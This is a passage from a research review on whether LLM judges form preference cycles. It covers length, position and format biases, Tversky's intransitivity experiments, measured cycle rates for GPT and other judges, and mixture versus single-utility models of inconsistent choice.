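A fixed bonus for whichever plan is longer can have the same effect. Suppose the bonus is 1.5 points. B is 1 point worse than A on quality but gains 1.5 for being longer, so B beats A, and C beats B in the same way. But C is 2 points worse than A and still gains only 1.5, so A beats C. Unlike being 300 words long, being longer depends on which other plan is in the comparison, so a judge that rewards it may have no single total for each plan.

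### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky used the threshold rule to produce cycles in people's choices. He gives the example of an employer who hires the more intelligent of two applicants unless their test scores are within three points of each other, in which case the employer hires the more experienced one. Tversky called this rule a lexicographic semiorder. In an ordinary lexicographic rule, the most important attribute settles the choice however small the difference, as a word's first letter does in a dictionary. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (2021) presents Tversky's threshold as a way to make that rule less rigid.

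Tversky tested the idea with five gambles. Gamble a offered a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00. Each later gamble raised the chance by 1 in 24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, so gamble e offered an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Cards showed the prizes as numbers but the chances as sectors of a disc, so that small differences in probability were hard to see. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when two gambles were adjacent in the series and the higher probability of winning when they were far apart.

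Tversky gave 18 Harvard undergraduates a preliminary test and invited back the eight whose choices fitted this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but also chose e over a 85% of the time. Another participant described following almost exactly the threshold rule. When asked whether the rule could lead to intransitive choices, that participant replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

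Because people don't always repeat their choices, Tversky tested weak stochastic transitivity: if someone chooses x over y and y over z at least half the time, they should choose x over z at least half the time. Six of the eight participants violated it in their observed choices, and Tversky judged the violation statistically significant for five. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 showed the cyclic pattern with the original gambles, but only six did when Tversky doubled the steps in probability between them.

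Psychologists still dispute how strong this evidence is. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) recounts that in 1985 Iverson and Falmagne found an error in Tversky's statistical test, and that their corrected test left only one significant violation. More accurate methods now give three. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober) argues that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences is lacking. Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices between gambles fit any lexicographic semiorder.

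Ranyard and colleagues reanalyzed Tversky's data and four replications. They found strong support for intransitive models in many participants. For about a fifth of all participants, an intransitive model in which people weigh the difference in prize against the difference in probability did better than the threshold rule. The bonus for the longer of two plans works similarly, so a judge could form cycles without a sharp threshold.

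### Whether judges use length conditionally

The closest evidence comes from judges that listen to spoken answers. *AudioJudge* (2025) examined pairs that human raters had called ties and found that every judge favored the longer answer. The bias mainly affected pairs that were close in quality. This fits the threshold rule, but it also fits a constant bonus for length, because such a bonus changes the chance of winning most when the answers are close in quality. Suppose the longer answer gets a bonus of 1 on the log-odds scale. If the two answers are equally good, the bonus raises its chance of winning from 50% to 73%. If the longer answer is worse by 4 on that scale, the bonus raises its chance only from 2% to 5%.

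The MT-Bench correlations are some evidence against the threshold rule, at least for material like MT-Bench's. If length alone decided one verdict in ten and was unrelated to the other nine, the correlation would be about 0.08, assuming normally distributed length differences. The highest correlation *Reliability without Validity* reports is 0.0103. A tendency for longer answers to be worse could hide the effect of length, but only by cancelling it almost exactly for all 21 judges.

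Researchers could test this directly by copying Tversky's design. They would write a chain of plans, each slightly worse and slightly longer than the one before, and have a judge compare every pair many times in both orders. If the judge gives length a steady bonus, the log-odds for neighboring plans add up to the log-odds for the first and last plans. If it follows the threshold rule, its verdict reverses somewhere along the chain. Soumik, KC and *AudioJudge* tested separate pairs, so their results can't distinguish the two rules. Conditional use of length is therefore a plausible but unproven source of cycles in judges.

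### Format, language and authorship

Several other biases also depend on the option itself. Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred an answer with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, to the same content in plain prose. On the scale used for padding, these four scored from +0.40 to +0.76, while the fifth, GPT-4o, scored +0.10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human readers chose the formatted version 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for the four judges.

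In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges, including GPT-5.1, on pairs with one answer in English and one in another language. Most of the judges favored the English answer, especially when the question was also in English. All plans in a tournament answer the same question, so a steady bonus for English would still give a consistent ranking.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor text it wrote. One proposed explanation is that judges favor text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. Zhou and colleagues found that predictability explained only part of the preference for English. Soumik compared answers by Gemini and Claude models and found that judges didn't uniformly favor answers from their own model family.

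If one model writes all the drafts in one language, a fixed bonus for authorship or language goes to every draft and cancels out. The bonus can change the winner when a scaffold collects plans from several models. Length and format usually vary even among drafts by the same model, so length and format biases remain.

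## How often verdicts form cycles and what produces them

The threshold rule for length is one way a judge could form cycles. Researchers measure how often real judges form them by collecting a verdict on every pair from a set of three or more options, then checking whether any single ranking fits all the verdicts. Published rates range from under 1% to more than 20%, and much of that spread comes from differences in how studies treat ties.

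### Measuring cycles

In their study of AlpacaEval, Xu and colleagues take three chatbots and calculate the percentage of instructions on which the judge's verdicts about the chatbots' answers are non-transitive. They call this the percentage of non-transitive cases.

Each of the three pairs can end in a win for either answer or in a tie, which makes 27 combinations. Thirteen fit a ranking that permits ties, and the other 14 don't. Only two of those 14 are cycles. Six have two wins and a tie, as when A beats B and B beats C but A ties with C. The remaining six have one win and two ties, as when A beats B but C ties with both. This last pattern violates transitivity only if a tie means indifference. An agent with a preferential gap between C and each of the other two could strictly prefer A to B without violating transitivity.

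Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, count only cycles. Their cycle incidence rate is the share of prompts for which the verdicts on four answers contain at least one cycle. Ties can't contribute to a cycle, so a judge that always declared a tie would have a rate of zero.

Both measures need a chance baseline. If a judge decides each pair by tossing a coin, three options give eight equally likely sets of verdicts. Six are rankings and two are cycles, so 25% of triples are cyclic. Four options give 64 sets of verdicts, of which 24 are rankings, so 62.5% contain a cycle. For n options the share is

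1 − n! / 2^(n(n−1)/2),

which is 88% for five options and 99.98% for eight, the number of candidates in Guan and Du's scaffold. Rates for sets of different sizes therefore aren't comparable as they stand. If there are no ties, a set of four with a cycle contains one or two cyclic triples out of four, so a rate of 8% for sets of four corresponds to between 2% and 4% for triples. Ties change the baseline as well. A judge that chose at random among win, loss and tie would be non-transitive on 52% of triples by Xu and colleagues' count.

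They also measure how far a judge's probabilities depart from a single scale even when no cycle appears. Let p_AB be the probability that the judge picks A over B, and s_AB its log-odds. Under the Bradley-Terry model the log-odds add up, so the other two pairs predict

p̂_AB = σ(s_AC − s_BC).

The soft non-transitivity deviation is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the observed and predicted probabilities, averaged over the three pairs. The divergence is zero when two distributions match and grows as they separate. For example, a judge that picks A over B with probability 0.7, and B over C with probability 0.7, should pick A over C with probability 0.84. If it picks A over C with probability 0.6, there is a deviation but no cycle. A deviation is weak evidence against a single ranking, because averaging a position-biased judge's verdicts over both presentation orders also produces a deviation.

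### A cycle from order alone

Suppose a judge always picks the plan it reads first, regardless of content. If a scaffold presents the pairs as (A,B), (B,C) and (C,A), the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is a cycle. If the scaffold presents the last pair as (A,C) instead, the same judge ranks A first, B second and C third. If the scaffold randomizes the order within each pair, this judge forms cycles exactly as often as the judge that tosses a coin.

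A much weaker bias is enough to produce a cycle when the plans are close in utility. Suppose A, B and C have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the judge adds 0.6 to whichever plan comes first. At temperature zero, it picks B from (B,A), C from (C,B) and A from (A,C), which forms a cycle. The bonus outweighs each gap of 0.5 but not the gap of 1 between A and C. A swap test would reveal the bias, because the judge's verdicts on the two closer pairs would flip.

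### GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo on AlpacaEval

Xu and colleagues used AlpacaEval's 805 instructions and existing answers from 20 chatbots. Their judges were GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, 2023 models that are far weaker than current ones. For each pair of answers, the researchers called the judge twice in each order at temperature zero, recorded its probability for each answer instead of just its verdict, and averaged the results. They treated an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

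The main test used four sets of three chatbots, chosen by how far apart the chatbots were on AlpacaEval's leaderboard. The table gives the share of non-transitive instructions with and without that band for ties.

| Chatbots, from strongest to weakest | GPT-4-Turbo, with band | GPT-4-Turbo, no band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clear gaps | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
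| Clear gap, then a close pair | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Close pair, then a clear gap | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All three close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

In the "no band" columns, fewer than 3% of cases are non-transitive for either GPT-4-Turbo or GPT-3.5-Turbo, and essentially all of these are cycles, because exact ties almost never occur without the band. These results are usually summarized with larger figures, about 4% to 8% for GPT-4-Turbo and 21% to 23% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, but most of the cases behind those figures are combinations that include a tie.

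GPT-3.5-Turbo's low rate of actual cycles doesn't show that it judges well. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of its three preferences flipped when the two answers were shown in the opposite order. Averaging over both orders pushed its preferences toward 0.5, and Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases, such as one toward longer answers, determined the preferences that remained. Such a bias produces a consistent ranking, as the length bonus did.

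With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, cycles were more common among closely matched options. The researchers repeated the analysis for all 6,840 ordered triples of the 20 chatbots, and both measures were highest among chatbots with nearly equal win rates. That case most resembles an agent's choice between drafts by one model.

They then asked whether the order of the answers explained the cycles. For the three closely matched chatbots, GPT-4-Turbo kept all three preferences after a swap on 217 of the 805 instructions. One of those 217 cases was non-transitive (a full cycle), compared with 67 of the other 588. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias isn't the only cause, and compare the judge's criteria for close answers to rock-paper-scissors. One case in 217 is weak evidence for that, and remaining random variation could also have produced it. Comparing the two groups may also overstate the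 effect of order, because verdicts that stay the same after a swap tend to involve answers of clearly different quality.

Having GPT-4-Turbo read both orders, instead of one picked at random, cut non-transitive cases by 17% to 44%. The improvement was smallest among the three close chatbots.

Even the averages over all instructions, which contain no cycles, show soft deviations from transitivity. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. Because AlpacaEval uses a single baseline, small deviations like this can reorder its leaderboard. When each of the 20 chatbots served as the baseline in turn, only 20% kept the same rank throughout.

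To address this, Xu and colleagues used a round robin, in which every chatbot meets every other, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to all the results. With a correction for length in both cases, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 95.0% under AlpacaEval's method to 96.4%. The length correction alone had raised AlpacaEval's figure from 81.4% to 95.0%, so verbosity bias distorted this leaderboard far more than non-transitivity did. Because a round robin needs more matches per chatbot as the leaderboard grows, they also tested matching a new chatbot only with opponents near its current rating. This takes about log₂(M) opponents on a leaderboard of M chatbots and gives nearly the same ranking.

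### Newer judges and sets of four

Liu and colleagues tested judges from 2025, which newer models have overtaken. They used RewardBench 2, a dataset with one good answer and three worse ones for each prompt, and let the judges declare ties. GPT-5.2's verdicts contained a cycle on 5.0% of prompts and DeepSeek-V3.2's on 8.2%. About 8% of comparisons ended in a tie, and a judge that tied that often but otherwise picked winners at random would have produced a cycle on about 53% of prompts.

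GPT-5.2's cycle rate, converted to triples, is roughly 1.3% to 2.5%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's is roughly 2% to 4%. GPT-4-Turbo's rate for three closely matched chatbots was about the same, at 2.86%. The models judged different sets of answers, so the comparison doesn't show whether judges have improved, but it gives no reason to think cycles have disappeared.

The paper reports cycle rates of 5% to 9% across several judges. It also gives a range of "up to 6.7%", which appears to come from a single judge, Qwen3-32B, whose rate varied from 2.3% to 6.7% across four wordings of the prompt. The lowest rate came from a prompt that told the judge to declare a tie whenever it was in doubt. That prompt also produced the lowest accuracy, 76.8%, compared with 85.7% for the prompt that produced the most cycles. A low cycle rate may therefore mean only that a judge often declares ties.

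Qwen3-32B's figures also suggest that most of its mistakes fit a single ranking. With the most accurate prompt, it disagreed with the dataset's labels on about 14% of comparisons. If each verdict were wrong independently with probability e, three options would form a cycle with probability e(1 − e), or about 12% here. Sets of four would contain cycles more often, but the judge formed one on only 6.7% of prompts. It probably misranks many answers consistently, as a judge that gives longer answers a bonus would.

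Liu and colleagues wanted to use the verdicts as rewards for training other models, so they removed the cycles. To rank the answers, their program places any answer with no losses at the top and any answer with no wins at the bottom, then repeats this among the remaining answers. When every remaining answer has both a win and a loss, it places the one with the largest surplus of wins at the top of those remaining. It then deletes each verdict that contradicts the ranking and rewards each answer by its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

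In simulations with 8 to 12 options and random errors in 10% to 30% of verdicts, 85% of the verdicts the program deleted were errors, compared with about 20% of all verdicts. A model trained on the resulting rewards scored 52.9% on Arena-Hard, a chatbot test, while one trained on plain win rates scored 51.6%. Scores varied by about one point between training runs, so the gain is small.

The method works because one wrong verdict usually conflicts with several right ones. When three plans form a cycle, each has one win and one loss, so the verdicts don't show which one is wrong, and the program uses a tie-breaking rule to choose which to delete. The simulations also assume that a true ranking exists and that errors are independent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that if a judge's preferences really are cyclic, for example because it weighs several qualities at once, their program may delete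 valid verdicts. The program's success therefore doesn't prove that cycles are random errors. Testing that requires statistical tests on repeated verdicts.

### Written reasoning can increase cycles

Xu and colleagues tested whether GPT-4-Turbo judged the three close chatbots more consistently when it explained its choice before naming a winner. They also tried giving it a checklist of criteria for each instruction and letting it declare ties.

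| Prompt | Instructions with no flipped preference | Non-transitive, with band | Non-transitive, no band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| Verdict only, checklist | 227 | 64 | 23 |
| Reasoning first | 301 | 153 | 47 |
| Reasoning first, checklist | 268 | 177 | 52 |
| Reasoning first, ties allowed | 210 | 144 | 92 |
| Reasoning first, checklist and ties allowed | 181 | 193 | 139 |

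Written reasoning made the judge less sensitive to order but doubled the number of non-transitive instructions, with or without the band. The checklist made little difference, and allowing the judge to declare ties added more cases.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports an effect that may explain the increase. When GPT-4o compared two MT-Bench answers, writing out its reasoning first cut the standard deviation of its verdict probabilities from 0.114 to 0.012, on a scale from 0 to 1. After writing an argument for one answer, the judge put nearly all the probability on a single verdict.

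The certainty that comes with reasoning can hide a slight preference. Suppose that, without reasoning, a judge gives plan A a probability of 0.9 in one presentation order and 0.3 in the other. The average is 0.6, so A wins. With reasoning, the probabilities might be 0.999 and 0.002, which average so close to 0.5 that the winner is almost a matter of chance. Having several such pairs in a set of plans makes a cycle more likely.

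Flipped verdicts contain useful information. Wang and colleagues had the small model Llama-3.1-8B compare pairs of answers in both orders, letting it reason and declare ties. Combining its two finished verdicts gave 56.7% accuracy on the original RewardBench. Averaging the verdict probabilities across the two orders, then choosing the most probable verdict, raised accuracy to 73.1%. Llama-3.1-8B is not one of the current generation of models trained to reason at length, so the effect may differ for newer judges.

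### Cycles among separately scored plans

Having the judge score each plan alone removes position bias between plans, but it doesn't always prevent cycles. Wang and colleagues point out that some ways of comparing two distributions of scores can be intransitive, including the rule that favors whichever answer is more likely to get the higher score. For example, let a judge give three plans these scores on a scale from 1 to 9, each with probability one third:

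| Plan | Possible scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

If the scaffold collects new scores for every comparison, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five cases out of nine. A majority vote over more calls would make the cycle more certain. Comparing average scores avoids the cycle because each plan then has a single number, and here the three plans tie.

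### Goldstein's argument that cycles are unavoidable

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that language models must have intransitive preferences because of how they produce text. A model asked to choose between two actions outputs the answer most likely to follow the question, which is a different task from working out which action has the higher expected value.

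The argument depends on two assumptions about the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers. The first is semantic coherence, meaning that the model's answers to related questions reflect a single underlying view. For example, if it gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked whether a claim is true, it should give "no" the same probability when asked whether the claim is false. The second is uncertainty, meaning that the model spreads its probability over several possible rankings of the options when asked about preferences.

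Goldstein's example uses four rankings.

| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

A is above B in the first and third rankings, so the model picks A over B with probability 0.6. Likewise, it picks B over C and C over A with probability 0.6 each. If it always outputs the more probable answer, its verdicts form a cycle, which a trader could exploit with a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent worse off. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern among voters in the 18th century. Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each voter's ranking is consistent.

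The example shows that a coherent but uncertain model can form cycles. It doesn't follow that spreading probability over enough rankings guarantees them, as Goldstein claims. Suppose a model gives the ranking A, B, C a probability of 0.4 and each of the other five rankings 0.12. It picks A over B, B over C and A over C, each with probability 0.64, so its more probable answers don't form a cycle. If we choose the probabilities of the six rankings at random, with every combination equally likely, the more probable answers form a cycle only one time in 16.

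Goldstein holds that any two rankings are enough to produce a cycle in models that draw their answers at random, but this too has exceptions. If one ranking is A, B, C and the other is B, A, C, the model always places C last, so no series of draws can produce a cycle. The claim holds for many other pairs, such as A, B, C and C, A, B.

Goldstein considers three replies. The first is that a model can be consistent within one conversation, where it reads its earlier answers before giving the next. Goldstein accepts this and suggests that each conversation might count as a separate agent. A scaffold that makes each comparison in a new prompt lacks this source of consistency. It could include the judge's earlier verdicts in each prompt, but then an early mistake might influence all the later ones.

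The second reply is that the model might have coherent beliefs and desires internally, even if its answers are incoherent. Goldstein answers that beliefs and desires have to produce action together, through something like an estimate of value, whereas a language model's output depends on which words are probable. On this view, a model with a hidden utility function would still give incoherent answers, and so would lack the coherence that many theories of belief require.

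The third reply rejects one of the two assumptions. A model could give up semantic coherence by settling A against B and B against C first, then forcing its answer on A against C to fit. Or it could be certain of one ranking. Goldstein expects training to work against both, because a model that predicts human text well has to reflect the variety in that text. But this argument is about learning to predict text, and developers train chatbots further after that stage. Wang and colleagues found that once a judge had written out its reasoning, its probabilities were close to certainty given that reasoning. Different reasoning might have led to a different verdict, so some of the uncertainty may just move to the reasoning step.

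These failures could be noise around a stable set of preferences even if the model's probabilities explain them exactly, which is Goldstein's reason for denying that they are noise. A judge that follows the Bradley-Terry model fits both descriptions. It draws every verdict from its probabilities, which can come from a coherent probability distribution over rankings, as Goldstein's argument assumes. It is also a noisy maximizer, and the answers it is more likely to give are always transitive. Goldstein mentions choosers of this type in a footnote and leaves open whether language models are among them.

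## Whether cycles are noise around a single ranking

Liu and colleagues treat cycles as measurement error around a true ranking, while Goldstein traces them to several rankings that a model holds at once. A judge may also really prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as it would under the threshold rule for length. These explanations predict different results when a scaffold repeats the same comparisons many times, so such tests can partly separate them. Most of these tests have covered gambles, moral choices or facts, and few have covered the quality of a text or plan.

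### Three models of an inconsistent chooser

In the simplest model, the judge has one utility for each option, and random error makes its verdicts vary. The Bradley-Terry model is of this type, with

P(A over B) = σ(u_A − u_B).

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a similar model in 1927. For each comparison, the judge draws a value for each option from a normal distribution and picks the option with the higher value. If A's values have mean μ_A and standard deviation s_A, and B's have μ_B and s_B, then

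P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Like σ, it turns zero into one half.

Two conditions test such models on three options at a time. Suppose the judge picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity, the condition that Tversky tested, then requires

P(A over C) ≥ ½,

and strong stochastic transitivity requires

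P(A over C) ≥ max[P(A over B), P(B over C)].

Si (2026) explains in *Is Complexity the Problem?* that the strong condition holds exactly when choice probabilities depend only on where the two options lie on a single utility scale. This is true of the Bradley-Terry model, and of Thurstone's model if every option has the same standard deviation. The weak condition requires much less, and *Identifying nontransitive preferences* points out that a chooser with a single utility function cannot violate it if the noise in each comparison is symmetric.

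In the mixture model, the judge has several rankings and draws one at random for each call. If θ(R) is the probability of ranking R, then P(A over B) is the sum of θ(R) over all the rankings that place A above B. Goldstein's four rankings are one such mixture. Condorcet's example is simpler, with three equally likely rankings:

- A, B, C
- B, C, A
- C, A, B

Two of the three place A above B, two place B above C, and two place C above A. The judge therefore picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability 2/3, and violates even the weak condition. No mixture of rankings can produce a more one-sided cycle. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three verdicts in a cycle, so the probabilities must satisfy

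P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

Condorcet's example reaches this limit exactly.

In the stable-cycle model, the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but gives the opposite verdict with probability e. Each of these three preferences is therefore reported with probability 1 − e. The judge violates the weak condition whenever e is below one half. If e is below one third, the three probabilities also sum to more than 2, so no mixture of rankings can explain the verdicts.

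The table compares an example of each model. In the one-utility example, A is ahead of B by 1 on the log-odds scale, and B is ahead of C by 1. In the stable-cycle example, the error rate is 10%.

| Model | Weak condition | Strong condition | Chance of a cycle, one call per pair | Chance of a cycle, majority of 11 calls per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One utility, equal noise | Holds | Holds | 13% | 0.3% |
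| Three equally likely rankings | Fails | Fails | 33% | 68% |
| Stable cycle | Fails | Fails | 73% | Over 99% |

Making more calls removes the cycle if the judge has one utility, but makes the cycle more certain under the other two models. A judge with one utility can still produce a cycle in the majority verdicts. If the three options are equally good, an odd number of calls per pair gives a cyclic majority a quarter of the time, no matter how many calls are made, so researchers need statistical tests.

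Pairwise verdicts also can't always distinguish the mixture from the stable cycle, because a stable cycle with an error rate of one third gives the same three probabilities as Condorcet's example. The scaffold can turn the mixture into a stable cycle. If the judge in Condorcet's example answered at temperature zero without reasoning first, it would produce the same cycle every time.

Studies of people have a similar ambiguity. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) notes that economists who study demand read a choice probability of 60% as the share of consumers who prefer an option, while psychologists read it as the variability of one person's choices. Either reading could fit a language model, because it has learned from text by people who disagree with one another.

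### Unequal noise under one utility

The strong condition can fail even if a judge has one utility for each option. In Thurstone's model, let A, B and C have means 1, 0.5 and 0, and standard deviations 0.1, 0.1 and 3. C might be a migration plan that relies on unfamiliar software, so that the judge's opinion of it varies widely between calls. Then

- P(A over B) = Φ(0.5/0.14) ≈ 0.9998
- P(B over C) = Φ(0.5/3.00) ≈ 0.57
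- P(A over C) = Φ(1/3.00) ≈ 0.63.

The strong condition requires the judge to choose A over C with probability at least 0.9998, so 0.63 is a large violation. Yet the means still give a single ranking, and the judge picks the better option more than half the time in every comparison. A majority vote over enough calls would therefore recover the ranking.

People's choices of snacks show the same pattern. In an experiment that Si reanalyzes, participants as a group chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58%, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61%. A mixture of preferences explains this if some people want chocolate, others want fruit, and most agree that KitKat is the better chocolate. But a single utility fits these three frequencies equally well if the value of Fruit Snacks varies about 18 times as much as the values of the other two. Si favors differences between people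 because, across the full data, they explain the failures of the strong condition better than hard comparisons do.

A single ranking can produce even larger violations if one particular pair is hard to compare. Si gives an example in which A is chosen over B with probability 0.9, B over C with probability 0.9, and A over C with probability only 0.6. No mixture of rankings can produce these probabilities, because the probability of C over A is 0.4, and 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 is more than 2. But they meet the weak condition and fit a chooser who ranks the options A, B, C and finds A and C hard to compare.

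A moderate condition requires P(A over C) to be at least as high as the lower of P(A over B) and P(B over C). Thurstone's model with independent noise always satisfies it, even when some options are noisier than others. Violations of the moderate condition would therefore count against that model, and violations of the weak condition would count against any single ranking with symmetric noise. Violations of the strong condition alone don't rule out either.

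### Llama models and Tversky's gambles

In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) gave ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models five sets of five gambles, with three of the sets based on Tversky's. Within each set, each model chose between the two gambles in every pair, in both orders. The researchers wrote every question in six formats, for example with percentages instead of fractions, and used ten random seeds, which produced 60,000 choices in total.

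They calculated two Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, for each combination of language model, gamble set and format. One compared weak stochastic transitivity with a statistical model that allows any choice probabilities, and the other compared a mixture of rankings with that same statistical model. Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors gave substantial evidence of a violation, ten against the mixture of rankings and one against weak stochastic transitivity. Llama 3 8B Instruct accounted for seven of the 11. All 11 came from language models fine-tuned for chat or for following instructions, and none from base models, which have only learned to predict text.

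These tests are demanding in that, with five options, only 12% of all possible sets of choice probabilities satisfy the weak condition and only 5% fit a mixture. But a model can also pass by having no preferences. If it always picks the first gamble, or picks at random, its combined frequency over both orders is about 50% for every pair. Such frequencies fit a mixture well, so the Bayes factor for the mixture model would favor transitivity. The Bayes factor for the weak condition would usually be inconclusive, since small random deviations could go in any direction. Song and colleagues found that the mixture model consistently explained the base models' choices best, which is also what nearly random choices would produce. The base models' low rate of violations is therefore weak evidence that they have stable rankings.

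Much newer models can still rank gambles differently depending on whether they are asked to choose between them or to value them. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* describes 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The models often chose a gamble with a good chance of a modest prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but put a higher value on the second. Their choices and valuations often disagreed even at the highest reasoning settings. Psychologists found the same reversal in people in the 1970s.

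If a gamble's price is the amount of money the model considers equally good, this reversal is a cycle. The model prefers the safer gamble to the riskier one, values the riskier one the same as its price, prefers that price to the safer gamble's lower price, and values that lower price the same as the safer gamble. However, the model could instead have one consistent ranking for choices and another for prices. An agent that only makes pairwise comparisons would then show no cycle.

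More reasoning may reduce such failures. According to Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, Tak and colleagues found widespread violations of the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, but substantially fewer in models that wrote more reasoning before they answered. By contrast, when GPT-4-Turbo judged chatbots, written reasoning doubled the number of non-transitive cases. Andrews also cites Chadwick and colleagues' observation that intransitive preferences leave language models open to money pumps.

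### Evidence for several rankings

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) make the most direct case for the mixture model in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They tested seven open-weight models on four tasks with 50 items each. The models had to say which of two US cities has more people, which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, which of two jokes is funnier, and which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. The last task, Moral Machine, takes its dilemmas from a large online experiment with human participants. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each task, in both orders and with four wordings of the prompt.

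For each set of three items, the researchers measured how far the probability of choosing A over C fell short of what the strong condition requires. They then simulated a chooser with one utility, whose choice probabilities depended only on the difference between two items' average win rates. The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly all cases. To check whether pooling different prompts or orders had caused the difference, they repeated the test with fixed wording and order. The excess shortfall remained in every case they report, ranging from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 0.09 for OLMo 3 7B on Moral Machine.

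They then fitted a mixture in which each component k has its own utilities θ and its own rate of coin tosses α:

P(i over j) = Σ π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) σ(θ_ik − θ_jk)].

The model draws component k with probability π_k. It then chooses by coin toss with probability α_k, and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry model with that component's utilities. The researchers allowed up to five components and summarized the result as an effective number of components, exp(−Σ π_k ln π_k), which is 1 when one component has all the weight and 2 when two components have equal weight. Asterisks mark fits that didn't converge well.

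| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

The extra components were tested by hiding all comparisons for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicting them from the rest. In most cases the mixture predicted the hidden comparisons at least as well as a single utility did. The gains were largest on half-lives and Moral Machine, and small or absent on cities and jokes.

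The components are sometimes easy to interpret. The human answers to Moral Machine had an effective number of components of 2.57. The largest, with 59% of the weight, corresponded to protecting children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, to protecting doctors, executives and other people of high status. Gemma 4 31B had a single component, which resembled the larger human one. The components of Gemma 3 12B matched neither human component.

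### What the strong test leaves open

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain the models' choices. But their null model gives every item the same noise distribution, so their test only supports rejecting a single ordering with equal noise. A model with one utility function and unequal noise, like the example with A, B and C, would also fail the test.

Their results suggest that something besides multiple rankings is involved. Eight entries in the table are 1.00, meaning that the mixture put essentially all its weight on one component, yet the strong test rejected a single utility in all eight cases. For OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, for example, the excess shortfall was among the largest in the study, even though the mixture had essentially one component.

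Holding the order fixed doesn't remove position bias. In each fixed-order test, the item with the lower number on the list came first in every pair, or second in every pair. Suppose the list is C, A, B, and the lower-numbered item comes first. The judge's utility for A is 1 higher than for B, its utility for B is 1 higher than for C, and it adds 1 to whichever item comes first. It then picks A over B with probability σ(2) = 0.88, B over C with probability σ(0) = 0.50, and A over C with probability σ(1) = 0.73. This violates the strong condition even though the judge has a single utility function and the same noise on every pair. The pooled test doesn't have this problem, because the average over both orders rises steadily with the utility gap. But it combines four wordings of the prompt, which may each produce a different ranking.

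Some of the components also look like uncertainty about particular items. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two components and 41st in the largest component. Triples that included Denver violated the strong condition more than twice as often as the average triple. This much variation in one city's estimated size is an example of unequal noise. If the model ranked every other city consistently, one erratic city could violate the strong condition but never the weak one. If Y always ranks above Z while X's rank varies, then X is above Z whenever it is above Y. X must therefore beat Z at least as often as it beats Y, which rules out a cycle.

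The number of weak violations would therefore be the most informative figure, but Chawla and colleagues don't report it. They report the size of the strong violations, some figures for how often these occur, and a related measure that doesn't separate weak violations from strong ones. The one violation they illustrate is weak. It is a cycle in which GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

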